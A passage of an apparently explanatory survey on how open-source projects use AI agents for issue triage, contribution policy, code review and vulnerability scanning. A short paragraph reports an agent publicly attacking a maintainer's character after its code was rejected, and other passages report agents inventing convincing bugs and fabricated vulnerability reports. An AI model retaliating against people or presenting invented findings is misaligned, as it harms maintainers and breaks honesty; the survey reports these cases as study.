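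An issue can also be closed without a new fix. Next.js, a web framework that Vercel also maintains, had 2,244 open issues on 10 August. *How we closed 1,500 GitHub issues in one month* (Hernanz, 2026) describes an agent that read each issue, searched for related fixes and, where necessary, tried to reproduce the bug on current versions. By 4 September the project had closed 1,462 issues, some of them outside this review. The agent's reasons for closing issues were mostly clerical: the bug had already been fixed (37%), the issue was a duplicate (19%), or the behaviour was intended (16%).

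This is still useful because dead issues make live ones harder to find. An earlier rule had closed issues after long inactivity, and Hernanz admits that it closed some real bugs. The agent looked for evidence instead of checking the date, and maintainers read that evidence before closing anything. Each investigation took 30 minutes on average, and Vercel eventually ran 200 at once. At that pace, investigating the whole backlog would take under six hours, but the maintainers needed weeks to go through the results.

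People had reopened only three of the 1,462 issues by 4 September. Hernanz takes this as a sign that most of the decisions were right. The evidence is fairly weak, since people had 14 days to ask for a reopening, some of those periods had not ended, and somebody who reported a bug years ago may have stopped reading the notifications. Vercel has since let agents close up to 25 issues a week without a maintainer. If the research agent's confidence is at least 80 out of 100, a second agent looks for reasons to keep the issue open, and the issue closes only if both agents agree. A wrongly closed issue is easy to reopen, so this is a sensible place to drop the human check, which Vercel has kept for code.

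### Letting the reporter test the fix

Astro, another web framework, involves the user who reported the bug before a pull request exists. Phillips's *How we built a software factory* describes four agents that work in sequence. The first reproduces the bug, the second adds logging to find its cause, and the third reads the tests and documentation to see whether the behaviour is intended. The fourth turns the reproduction into a failing test and writes a fix. The agents run separately and pass on their findings in a file, because a model working on a fix tends to produce one even when there is no bug.

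The system then builds a preview release, a temporary version of Astro with the fix, and posts installation instructions on the issue. The reporter tries it in the project where the bug appeared. If it works, the automation opens a pull request. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Cuts Astro Github Issues by 85% with AI Agents* (2026) describes a case from July in which a reporter confirmed the bot's fix to Astro's Container API. Astro's creator, Fred Schott, told the newsletter Latent Space that all this happens "before we even look at it".

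Reporters are well placed to check that a fix works, since they have the exact settings and data that triggered the bug, which a maintainer may spend hours trying to recreate. But they can't tell whether the fix breaks something for other users. Phillips describes bugs in Astro's hot module replacement, which updates a page during development without reloading it. The bot kept changing one condition in the code. Each change fixed the reported bug but caused others, because no test covered that condition. A reporter could have correctly confirmed that each change fixed the reported bug. The bot stopped only when a maintainer added a comment explaining why the condition was there.

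Phillips reports that the team cut open issues from over 200 to about 30 without closing old issues unread. These figures come from Cloudflare, which sells a platform for running agents like these.

### Taking the report and refusing the code

The Astro work led Schott to create Flue, a framework for building agents, where he no longer accepts outside code. The project automatically closes every outside pull request and turns it into an issue if it concerns a bug, or a discussion if it proposes a feature. Latent Space reports that Schott treats these as leads. Maintainers decide what to pursue, and their own agents then do the research, design, coding and initial review.

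tldraw, a drawing tool whose source code anyone can read, closes outside pull requests without converting them. tldraw's *Contributing* page has the current wording: "we are not accepting external contributions." Users can still open issues, and can link to their own copy of the code if an example would help. This resembles the etiquette proposed by Saffron (2025), in *Your vibe coded slop PR is not welcome*, who asks people to share AI-made prototypes as branches or short videos, and never as pull requests. A prototype can show what somebody wants without asking a maintainer to judge every line.

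tldraw's founder explains how he got there in a post of January 2026. Ruiz (2026), in *Stay away from my trash!*, had written a command that let Claude turn his hasty notes into full issues. When a note was too vague, Claude sometimes invented a bug or a useless solution and wrote it up convincingly. Outsiders then gave these issues to their own agents and sent in pull requests for problems that did not exist. In the past his bad issues had looked bad, and nobody would have spent hours writing code for them.

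Ruiz doesn't object to AI-written code and expects his own team to use agents, but he no longer values outsiders' use of them. He argues that if code is easy to write and bad patches look like good ones, the value of an outside code contribution is "probably less than zero". He wants outsiders to contribute reports, discussion and perspective instead.

His own story suggests a problem with that plan, though. An agent can write a convincing bug report as easily as a convincing patch, and Hernanz says agents have already increased the number of detailed reports that the Next.js team has to review. Refusing code removes what takes the most work to check, but somebody still has to try to reproduce a false report. Agents like Astro's help most with reproduction, because it gives a fairly clear result and doesn't require a maintainer to be present.

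### What projects allow

Other projects still accept outside code but restrict how people may produce it. The programming language Zig has the strictest rules. Its *Code of Conduct* bans "LLM-generated content, whether it be code or prose", and the use of language models for editing, translation, brainstorming or finding bugs. The version that Willison (2026) quoted in April covered only issues, pull requests and comments.

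Gentoo, a Linux distribution, adopted its ban on 14 April 2024. *Project:Council/AI policy* (2024) forbids contributing any content "created with the assistance of Natural Language Processing artificial intelligence tools". The ban covers contributions to Gentoo itself, but not AI-written code in the outside programs it distributes. NetBSD, an operating system, stops just short of a ban. Since May 2024, its guidelines have presumed that code from a language model is tainted, meaning that its licensing is in doubt, and have required written approval from the core team before anyone adds it.

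These projects have different reasons. Copyright is the main one for NetBSD. Michał Górny, who proposed Gentoo's policy, shared that concern. According to heise's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code*, he also objected to AI's energy use and its effect on workers, and did not trust every contributor to notice plausible nonsense. Better models would weaken only the last objection.

The Linux kernel makes a person responsible for code written with AI. According to its documentation, contributors should name the AI tool they used, and an agent may not add the "Signed-off-by" line, with which a person certifies the right to submit the code. Whoever signs must have reviewed the code and takes responsibility for all of it. A draft policy from LLVM, the compiler project, applied the same principle to reviewers, who could use AI to help with feedback but could not leave the decision to it. The draft also called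 contributions "extractive" if they take more of maintainers' time than they are worth.

Rules like these require contributors to understand their code, which a maintainer can't directly observe. Apache DataFusion, a database query engine, tries to make that understanding observable. A draft of its rule for AI-assisted pull requests, discussed by its maintainer Andrew Lamb, requires authors to understand the core ideas from end to end and defend them during review. They may include parts they don't understand if they point them out. But a contributor can paste the reviewer's questions into a chatbot and paste back the answers.

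DataFusion has also limited how many pull requests a person can have open, after some contributors sent more than ten in a day. Maintainers can apply a limit without judging who or what wrote the code. It would have stopped the 106 pull requests that OpenClaw received from one person, but not the ten people who each added the same search engine. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* describes a similarly mechanical check. AutoGPT, an agent project, warns agents that it closes pull requests that don't follow its template. This check would have caught many of the patches Ruiz complained about, whose authors nearly always ignored the template, but it would miss a patch from an agent that fills in the template perfectly and is still wrong about the bug.

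Bans also have drawbacks. Willison reports that the developers of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, made compilation four times faster in their modified copy of Zig's compiler. They decided not to offer the work to Zig because of the ban. A Zig core contributor later explained that the project would have refused the patch anyway, for reasons related to the language's design, which weakens the example.

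de Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, has a better one. He offered the game engine Godot a small fix that his team already used in production, one of 60 to 80 improvements in its own copy. He disclosed that he had used AI, and Godot rejected it under its rules. He argues that such rules penalise the people who are honest about their tools and leave good fixes in private copies. Godot's side of it, in Godot's 2026 contribution policy, is that it has few qualified reviewers and was already overwhelmed before AI-generated contributions increased. A project in that position can turn away good code and still gain, if sorting the good from the bad would have taken more time than the fixes save. For de Icaza's patch alone, it probably lost.

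### Why maintainers' experiences differ

Long-time open source maintainers describe very different experiences of the past year. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026) describes being overwhelmed. Many newcomers send him large changes with long descriptions that contain little information about the problem, then answer his comments within minutes in what looks like unedited AI text. He can prompt an agent himself, so he gains nothing by passing messages to someone else's agent. Because of the queue, he often takes weeks to respond to established contributors, and larger projects, such as work on DataFusion's join ordering, have slowed down.

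De Icaza estimates that about 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, his terminal library, involve AI, and he is mostly grateful for them. Early AI patches treated symptoms and weren't worth merging, but over the last year they have started to land "in the right ballpark". He sees each pull request as proof that a user hit a real problem and cared enough to send something. He runs review agents from two companies on a patch before reading it line by line, and if the author disappears, he finishes the work himself.

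The difference may be partly due to who sends the patches. People who embed a terminal in their own app have usually met the bug they are fixing, and Lamb also now gives top priority to pull requests from actual users. A well-known database project also attracts people who want a contribution to show employers, a motive the Joplin team mentions. Volume matters too. De Icaza acknowledges that his patient style of review is hard to scale when a few maintainers are already stretched, and he pays for the review agents himself.

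*AI made open source fun again* (Balter, 2026) describes a WordPress plugin for managing documents that Balter began in 2011 and had nearly abandoned. It had seven commits (saved sets of changes) in 2023 and four in 2024. In 2026, up to 7 November, it had 756, including 478 from agents working for him. He says he carefully read every diff. Commits measure activity, not quality, but these show that one person could resume work on a project that at least 2,000 websites depend on, one of which belongs to the UK's Ministry of Justice. Hardly any of this work involved strangers' patches. Balter chose every task his agents worked on, so he never had to wonder why a change existed.

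An agent can retaliate publicly when a maintainer rejects its code. Information Age reports that in February, after the maintainer Scott Shambaugh declined code from an agent called MJ Rathbun, the agent published a post attacking his character and accusing him of prejudice. Its anonymous operator later apologised and claimed not to have told it to publish the post. One case is little evidence of how often this happens, but a volunteer might reasonably think of it before rejecting another agent's contribution.

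### Where new maintainers come from

*Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (Cro, 2026) explains why the Zig project bans AI-assisted contributions. Cro, who works for the foundation behind Zig, says a maintainer often needs longer to correct a newcomer's first pull request than to write the change from scratch. Zig helps newcomers anyway, betting that some will become trusted contributors whose work far outweighs the effort of helping them. Since the project can't bet on everyone, he thinks it irrational to choose people who rely on language models when plenty of others don't. He accepts that someone could use the models well, but most of the AI-assisted pull requests that Zig received did not compile, ran to 10,000 lines, or came from people who were secretly passing on a model's replies.

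This also answers the complaint that nobody can reliably detect AI-written code. If Zig wants a working relationship with contributors, it doesn't need to catch every AI-written patch, because someone who can't discuss his own code will eventually be noticed. The harder question for Cro is whether using AI stops someone from becoming a good contributor. sfirke writes in *Expectations for first-time Superset pull request authors in the age of AI* that most of the top contributors to Apache Superset, a data visualisation project, seem to use it. But they may have learned the code before they had agents, so their success doesn't show that a beginner can learn it while using them. The type checker mypy is neutral on AI in general but discourages new contributors from using it, because it wants people who will understand the code in the long term. Scientific Python's *Proposal to strengthen SciPy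 AI policy* quotes mypy's rules on this.

Lamb has drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same shortage of time. DataFusion allows AI, and he now gives priority to users, earlier contributors, pull requests that others have approved, and GitHub accounts more than a year old. He thinks AI tools now teach programming better than an overworked maintainer can. Bathija's figures give some support to sorting by track record. OpenClaw merged 8.2% of pull requests from first-time contributors and 18.6% from those with more than five. But it still did not merge about four out of five from the experienced group, and if every project preferred people with a track record, nobody could build one. Lamb admits this and trusts that motivated people will find a way.

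Agents that write code make newcomers less necessary in the short run, which worries Schott. He asks what happens if a project keeps shrinking to a few people and they go on holiday. The small, well-described bugs that projects used to set aside for beginners are also the easiest to give to an agent.

Flue and tldraw are relying on discussion to bring people in instead, and the history of Balter's plugin gives some hope that this can work. In 2017 a stranger named Neil James reported a bug in one of the plugin's features. He went on to write features himself, and he maintained the plugin from 2019 to 2024 while Balter was mostly absent. Flue and tldraw would both still welcome a bug report like his. But he became a maintainer by writing code that somebody accepted, which took about two years. tldraw's policy is less than a year old, so it is too early to tell whether discussion will bring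 in maintainers there.

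## Reviewing pull requests with agents

A review agent examines a change and comments on it, approves it or asks for corrections. It works in the same kind of loop as the agent that wrote the code, often with the same model, so a team can get a review within minutes for a few dollars. The review's value depends on whether it finds faults that everything else would miss, and on how much time people lose to its false warnings.

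### From diff to comment

Suppose an agent has fixed the calendar program's spring bug and opened a pull request. The review agent starts with the diff and the description. Four changed lines give it little context, so it searches the repository for code that calls the time-conversion function and finds the reminders, the exports and the weekly view. It also reads the project's rules, which are often in an instruction file (a file of directions for agents, such as AGENTS.md, kept in the repository), and learns that the program stores every time in UTC.

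The review agent then lists three possible faults: the new code may pick the wrong hour in autumn, when the clocks go back and 1:30 occurs twice; the exporter may pass a time without a time zone; and one variable has a misleading name. The agent writes a short test for the autumn case, and the test fails. It finds that the exporter adds the zone before the call, so it drops that concern, and it drops the variable name as too minor to mention. It posts one comment on the pull request, giving the line, the input, the expected result and the actual result. After the author's agent corrects the code, the review agent reruns the test and reads the new diff, because a correction can introduce a new fault.

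Agents often review pull requests without running the code. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) logged how ten models reviewed pull requests. Reading and searching made up 75% of the agents' turns, and running code only 8%. Running the code was sometimes useful. Claude Opus 5, reviewing a change to the video downloader yt-dlp, fetched about 25 archived web pages and ran the new code. It reported that the code found IDs on only two of the nine livestream pages it tried, which a reviewer could not have learned from the diff alone.

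Some systems split the work among several agents. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) describes four agents that each review the diff once and a separate agent that makes the corrections. Only the correcting agent has editing tools, so the reviewers can't change the code they are judging. The reviewers can read the whole repository but may report only problems that the pull request introduces or exposes. Without that limit, the review of a four-line change could list unrelated problems from across the project.

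### Precision and recall

Recall is the share of faulty changes that an agent flags. Precision is the share of flagged changes that are faulty. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and that an agent flags 60% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. It then flags 30 faulty changes and 95 sound ones, so its recall is 60% and its precision is 24%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
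| Faulty | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The agent's recall is 60%, but its precision is only 24%, since 30 of the 125 changes it flags are faulty. It wrongly flags one sound change in ten, but sound changes outnumber faulty ones 19 to 1, so about three in four of its alarms are false. If 100 of the changes were faulty instead of 50, the same agent's precision would be 40%. Precision on one project is therefore a poor guide to precision on another with a different rate of faults.

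If the team treats the absence of a flag as approval, it accepts all 875 unflagged changes, including 20 faulty ones. That is a fault rate of 2.3%, down from 5% before the review.

*OpenCodeReview* (2026) measured this trade-off for several tools, though it counted individual comments, while the example counts changes. Claude Code, tested with two models, found 23–29% of the known problems with a precision of 7–8%. Codex found 5% with a precision of 28%. The paper's own tool found 12–20% with a precision of 25–38%. The tool's developers ran the comparison, so the ranking needs outside confirmation. The precision figures are probably too low for every tool, because a correct comment counts as false if the problem it describes is not on the list of known problems.

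### Sashiko and the Linux kernel

Sashiko is an agent system that reviews patches for the Linux kernel. Google engineers developed it, released it in March 2026 and said Google would fund its reviews, according to Conffab's *Google Engineers Launch “Sashiko” For Agentic AI Code Review* (2026). Sashiko monitors the mailing lists where kernel developers send their patches.

The Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5* lists eleven stages of review. The system first checks whether the purpose of the patch makes sense and whether the code does what the patch's message claims. Separate stages then cover execution flow, memory and other resources, locking, security, and the handling of hardware. Another stage merges duplicate concerns. Sashiko also keeps a list of concerns it dismissed and compares the two lists, keeping a concern only if the code supports it. Finally, it checks for false alarms, estimates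 severity, and writes the result as a polite email reply.

With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sashiko found 53.6% of the bugs in a test based on the last 1,000 kernel commits marked as fixing an earlier one. The Linux Foundation calls this "already above the human level" in some sense, because human reviewers had missed every one of those bugs. But the test included only bugs that reviewers had missed, so they would score zero on it however good they were.

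The Linux Foundation puts Sashiko's false-positive rate "well within 20% range", based on limited manual checks. If that means under 20% of its findings are wrong, its precision is above 80%, which would be excellent. If it means Sashiko flags up to 20% of sound patches, its precision could be very low. For example, if 50 of 1,000 patches were faulty, it would raise 27 correct alarms and up to 190 false ones, so its precision could be as low as about 12%. The first meaning is more likely, because people checking by hand would probably start from the findings. The Linux Foundation also says that most doubtful findings fall in a grey zone and that a second run on the same patch may find different bugs.

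### What the newest benchmarks show

Yang and colleagues built CRBugBench, a benchmark of 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects. Half the tasks contain a bug that a human reviewer pointed out before the merge, and half contain one that reviewers missed and people found afterwards. The agent receives the repository as it stood at the time, without being told that there is a bug, and ranks its findings by severity. Three language models then judge whether any of its top five findings matches the known bug. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells Copilot, and they ran the main comparison in Copilot's command-line tool, where a model from Anthropic did best.

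| Model | Found, of bugs that reviewers had caught | Found, of bugs that reviewers had missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |

The best result, averaged over both halves, rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026, so any claim about what review agents can't do needs a date and a model name.

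These results partly answer a question Monperrus left open, which is how agents compare with people at finding defects. Opus 5 found nearly two thirds of the bugs that human reviewers had let through, which supports his view that human review misses a lot. But it missed a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught. Together, people and Opus 5 found 82.1% of the bugs, about ten percentage points more than Opus 5 alone. Human review after an agent's review therefore still has some value, at least for this model and these projects. Yang and colleagues also found that people were relatively better at catching maintainability problems, and agents at catching severe bugs and reliability problems.

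CRBugBench has no bug-free changes, so it can't measure how often an agent reports a bug where there is none. Opus 5 produced about six findings per review, and the benchmark credits only the one that matches the known bug. The others may include more real bugs, useful advice or mistakes.

Review systems did much worse on a smaller benchmark, *CR-Bench-v2*. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) at Nutanix, a cloud software company, tested nine systems using older models on 174 bugs from Python projects, and the best found about a third. GPT-5 mini, which appears in both benchmarks, found 33.7% of the bugs in CR-Bench-v2 and 33.4% of the CRBugBench bugs that human reviewers had missed, the group most similar to the bugs in CR-Bench-v2. Some of that agreement may be luck, because the model was set up differently in the two tests. Still, it suggests that scores are higher in CRBugBench mainly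 because it tested newer models and included bugs that people had caught.

Performance was also worse on private code. Yang and colleagues built another 800 tasks from two very large repositories at one company, and scores fell by up to 25.5%. In the open-source tasks, 46.1% of the bugs were visible in the diff alone, compared with 22.8% in the company's code. This difference accounted for about a fifth of the drop. A company should therefore test a review agent on its own past bugs before relying on a public score.

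### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

If two reviewers each miss 40% of faults and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%.

But some faults may be invisible to both, for example because neither knows that a customer's program depends on the old behaviour. Suppose a quarter of all faults are like this and each reviewer still misses 40% overall. Each must then miss 20% of the remaining three quarters, since 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4. Together they miss

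0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.28, or 28%.

A third reviewer of the same kind lowers the miss rate only to 25.6%, whereas three independent reviewers would miss 6.4%. Adding more reviewers of the same kind cannot bring the rate below 25%.

People and agents also seem to share some blind spots. By design, half of the bugs in CRBugBench are ones that people missed, and Opus 5 missed 28.1% of the bugs. If these misses were independent, 14% of the bugs would have escaped both, but 17.9% did. These figures exclude bugs that nobody has found.

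The best available test gives little support to practitioners' advice to have a model from another vendor review the code. Yang and colleagues had an agent merge three separate reviews into one. When all three reviews came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the merged review found an average of 60.8% of the bugs, compared with 57.3% for a single review. With one review each from GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, it found 59.8%. Both arrangements cost about three and a half times as much as a single review.

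The test may still understate the benefit of mixing models. The merging agent kept only three or four findings, so it may have discarded bugs that only one model noticed. Much of the code in the benchmark also predates coding agents, so the results provide little evidence about the case Osmani warned about, where the reviewer tends to miss the same problems as the model that wrote the code.

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million agentic pull requests and found an AI review on 248,641 of them. In 208,145 cases, the product that wrote the code also reviewed it. A different product reviewed 45,269 pull requests, and some had both kinds of review. One product can offer several models, and two products can use the same one, so these counts don't show how often the same model wrote and reviewed the code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb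 did not measure whether the reviews were correct, so their data can't show whether reviews from a different product catch more problems.

### Adversarial review

An agent that has just written a change is a poor judge of it. Its context, the text that the model receives on each turn, contains all the reasons it gave for its choices, and a mistaken assumption there will look like an established fact. A reviewer with a fresh context doesn't start from that assumption, but it may not know what the user asked for, or that the team chose an odd-looking behaviour on purpose.

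Adversarial review goes further than a fresh context by instructing a separate agent instance to assume the change is wrong and find out how. In the calendar example, it would look for a date, time zone or calling function that makes the conversion fail. Bun's move from Zig to Rust, discussed later, used paired reviewers.

One reason for this method is that agents easily accept what they read. In one CRBugBench task, from the browser-testing project Selenium, every model endorsed a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both described its intended behavior. In another, from the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 judged the rest of the file against the faulty line. A fresh context would not have prevented either mistake, because the misleading text was part of the change or the project. A team could give the reviewer the original issue first and the author's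 description only after the reviewer has listed its concerns. The author agent's log, which Osmani wants attached to the pull request, can also pass on the author's mistake.

Telling an agent to find a fault also encourages it to report one where none exists. Suppose that in the earlier example this instruction raises recall from 60% to 80% but makes the agent flag 30% of the sound changes. The agent now raises 40 correct alarms and 285 false ones, and precision falls from 24% to 12%. If a separate check then removes 80% of the false alarms and, by mistake, 10% of the correct ones, 36 correct alarms and 57 false ones remain. Recall is now 72% and precision 39%, both higher than at the start. These numbers are invented, but they show why an adversarial reviewer's findings need a strict check. The strictest is a test that fails on the new code, provided the test checks for the right behaviour.

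Yang and colleagues tested an instruction that asked for more comprehensive findings, though not an adversarial one. It raised the average detection rate of GPT-5.6 Sol by 5.3 percentage points at a similar cost, but had almost no effect on Opus 5, which already reported more. Pereira and colleagues had models criticise and revise their own reviews. Every model then found more bugs, and a larger share of its comments was useful. So a checking pass seems to help even without a second agent, though newer models may need less prompting to do it.

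### One narrow question

Most review agents look for any kind of problem, but Datadog, which sells monitoring software, has one that looks only for reliability risks and ignores style. According to a conference preview by AAIF, an organisation that promotes AI agents, the company handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week. The agent looks for faults that could cause an outage, such as a missing timeout or a "stampede", in which many requests hit a slow database at once because the cache of recent answers is empty. It verifies each concern, then explains which line is likely to cause the problem.

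Limiting a review to a short list of faults reduces the number of comments and lets the team write instructions and checks for those faults. Someone else has to catch the rest. For example, a reliability review would not flag a calendar that shows appointments an hour late.

AAIF gives no results for the reviewer. The closest figure is in OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026), which may describe a different system. Datadog rebuilt the pull requests that had contributed to past incidents, ran Codex on each, and asked the engineers responsible whether its comments would have made a difference. They said yes in more than 10 cases, about 22%, so Datadog must have examined around 50 incidents. OpenAI sells Codex, and the engineers already knew what had gone wrong, which makes a vague warning seem more useful than it would have at the time. OpenAI gives no count of false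 alarms. Datadog could get one by running Codex on the same number of harmless pull requests.

Even so, the method is worth copying at other companies. It uses faults that passed human review and then hurt the company, and it relies on answers from the people who know those faults best.

### Advice, veto or approval

A project can treat a review agent's comments as advice, or it can let the agent block or approve merges. Blocking requires high precision. In the example with 1,000 changes, an agent that could block merges would stop 30 faulty changes but also hold up 95 sound ones. Approving requires high recall, since the same agent would approve 20 faulty changes.

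Developers complain immediately when an agent wrongly rejects a pull request, but nobody complains about a wrongful approval until the fault does damage, which may be months later. A team that adjusts its agent in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it too lenient.

On GitHub, agents have mostly advised on pull requests. Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, examined 3,109 reviewed agentic pull requests. Where agents were the only reviewers, they left comments but never approved the change or formally requested corrections. Vercel's AI SDK factory gives its reviewing agent more authority, but a person merges the changes.

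Pereira and colleagues conclude, based on systems that found a third of the bugs, that agents should assist human reviewers and not control merges. Yang and colleagues tested much stronger models and still support fully automatic review only for narrow changes where a mistake would do little harm. This fits a policy in which maintainers decide which changes to read based on risk. It also leaves room for a veto in special cases, such as letting an agent block a merge only if it attaches a failing test.

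### Why acceptance is a weak measure

Companies that sell review agents often report how many comments developers accept. Researchers have used similar measures, because platforms record them automatically.

In the largest study, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) collected 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, covering 2022 to November 2025. For comments that proposed specific replacement code, they checked whether the merged code had moved closer to the proposal. Developers adopted 56.5% of people's suggestions and 16.6% of agents'. Agents made more than three times as many suggestions, so each group produced about 14,500 adopted changes. But developers had to reject or ignore over 73,000 suggestions from agents, compared with about 11,000 from people.

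*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Sun and colleagues in which AI reviewers' comments led to code changes less often than people's did. Chowdhury and Ferdous cite an analysis in which developers addressed 60% of human comments and between 0.9% and 19.2% of review agents' comments, depending on the tool.

These rates measure what developers did with a comment, which doesn't always reflect whether the comment was right. Busy developers may ignore a real bug, or fix it in a way that doesn't resemble the suggestion. They may also accept a harmless change to get the pull request merged, or a bad one because it sounds convincing. In Zhong and colleagues' data, adopted suggestions from agents increased the length and complexity of code more than those from people did. If a coding agent wrote the change, it may apply every suggestion, so a high acceptance rate could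 mean only that the agent follows instructions. Only 928 of the 278,790 conversations involved an agent reviewing an agent's code, too few to settle the question.

The acceptance rate for a reviewer's comments also doesn't account for the faults it missed. Pereira and colleagues tested Gemini Code Assist, a commercial review agent from Google, and judged 78.0% of its comments useful, but it detected only 8.1% of the known bugs.

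Chowdhury and Ferdous found that, among pull requests with comments but no formal decision, projects merged 45.20% of the 281 reviewed only by agents and 68.37% of the 1,176 reviewed only by people. They set out to test a claim in a report by the vendor Qodo that 80% of pull requests receive no human comment once AI review is enabled, but merge rates can't refute a claim about how often people comment. The lower merge rate may also partly reflect maintainers ignoring changes they don't want, which leaves only the agent's comments on record, and some of the unmerged changes should not have been merged.

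Chowdhury and Ferdous suggest that noisy comments contributed to the failures. They searched the comments on the 98 closed pull requests that only agents had reviewed for words connected with serious problems. By this measure, fewer than a third of the comments seemed to matter in 60.2% of those pull requests. But they didn't do the same for merged pull requests, which may have had just as much noise. The most common reviewer among the 98 was GitHub's security scanner, so the results are not only about language models.

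### How delegated review goes wrong

A reviewer that posts many trivial comments trains people to stop reading them. Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests*, had GPT-5.1 score 7,416 comments by 29 review bots on 4,532 agentic pull requests. Pull requests with more comments had less relevant comments on average and took longer to resolve. Both correlations were weak (about 0.2 in magnitude), and large changes would naturally attract more comments and take longer. Silence from developers is an easy sign to watch for. In Zhong and colleagues' data, 85% to 87% of the conversations that agents started ended with the agent's first comment. Limiting the number of comments loses few correct findings because agents rank their findings well. Across the models in CRBugBench, 89% of the correct findings were among the top three.

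Approval by habit is harder to see in a project's records. An agent may approve a change because the description sounds right, as in the Selenium case, and a person may then approve it because the agent did. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. These developers found more minor problems than those without the reviews, but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. The reviews drew their attention to what the AI had noticed. A maintainer should be suspicious of approvals that take the same few minutes whatever the size of the change, and of a reviewer that has not objected to anything for weeks. Maintainers can test both the agent and the human reviewers by submitting a change with a known bug.

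Correction loops occur when a review agent comments, a coding agent changes the code, and the review agent finds something else. If the loop ends only when a review produces no comments, and the reviewer comments on 90% of sound changes, even a sound change will go through an average of ten reviews. Each unnecessary correction may also introduce a real fault. The signs are a growing number of review rounds and code that changes back and forth, as when Astro's bot kept altering one condition. According to AAIF, Amazon's audit of more than 6,000 failed agent runs found that endless loops and timeouts caused nearly a third of the failures, though this covers agents in general. A project can let only serious findings reopen a change, and it can limit the number of rounds and call a person when the limit is reached. The system in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* avoids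 the problem by having one round of review and one of corrections.

Faults outside the diff are the hardest to fix. Yang and colleagues found that agents' odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the diff. The agents opened the file containing the fault in 95.6% of runs but identified the fault in only 56.2%, so they seldom failed for lack of access. They often didn't know how the rest of the project behaved or what an outside library required.

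Human reviewers sometimes supply this knowledge. Farrag examined 92,042 of their comments on agentic pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change, which is probably an undercount. For example, a reviewer of a documentation change in Arize's Phoenix project suggested highlighting a function from a file outside the pull request because it was the more common choice. An agent can find such a function by searching, but it can't determine which one people prefer unless someone has written that down. Yang and colleagues recommend giving review agents this kind of project knowledge. If bugs keep appearing in files that the reviewed changes never touched, the agents still lack some of it.

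## Searching for and fixing vulnerabilities with agents

A review agent examines one change before the merge, whereas a security agent searches a project's existing code, some of it decades old, for vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a fault that lets an attacker do something the program should prevent. Agents now find real vulnerabilities faster than maintainers can check and fix them. The same agents can also write fixes, so a maintainer with a long queue can either release a fix that nobody has read or leave a known vulnerability unfixed.

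### From threat model to disclosure

The work starts with a target and a threat model, which describes what an attacker might control and what the program must protect. In the calendar program, an invitation from a stranger could be hostile, but an attacker gains little by editing the user's own settings file, because anyone who can edit it already controls the account. An agent that doesn't know this may file an accurate but unhelpful report that a malformed settings file crashes the program.

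The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* reports that in August 2026 the foundation ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 230 of its repositories in three days. Beforehand, the committees behind 75 projects wrote threat models describing what their software trusts by design, what it leaves to whoever runs it, and what is out of scope. The foundation's security team checked each threat model against the code. Scans that used a reviewed threat model cost about a fifth less, because the agents did less work rediscovering design decisions. The foundation also reports few false positives, but it gives no counts, and Anthropic donated the scanning capacity.

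The agent then looks for places where hostile input reaches code that treats it as safe. Older tools do some of this. Fuzzers, for example, feed a running program huge amounts of odd input to see if it crashes. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the data-transfer program curl, writes in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that agents can also detect when code doesn't do what its comment describes, check code for systems the team can't test on, and draw on information about how outside libraries behave.

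When the agent suspects a flaw, it tries to write a reproducer, a small program or file that triggers the failure. It estimates the severity and drafts a patch, then checks that the reproducer no longer works, that the existing tests still pass, and that the same mistake doesn't occur elsewhere. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maintainers so that they can release a fix before attackers learn the details. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the convention is for the finder to publish the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner.

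### What a reproducer proves

*High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) analyzes a typical false report. The function it blamed did not exist, the debugging session was invented, and the crash never happened. A maintainer can take hours to discover this by reading, because the report is fluent and the code is complicated. Running a reproducer usually takes far less time, and if the crash was invented, it won't occur. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation says a report with a working exploit is "basically job done for an engineer". Maintainers can also turn the reproducer into a permanent test.

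A reproducer can't establish whether the behaviour is a vulnerability, though. In December 2025 someone showed that curl could accept the wrong security certificate for a web address that began with a dot. The bug was real, and the team fixed it on 8 December. But the internet's naming system doesn't allow such addresses, so in most cases an attacker would already need access to the victim's machine. The team therefore refused to assign a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg in *Tag Archives*, the reporter appealed to MITRE, which asked curl for its reasons in February, May and June before agreeing with the team on 24 June, more than six months after the fix.

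### How curl's false reports became real ones

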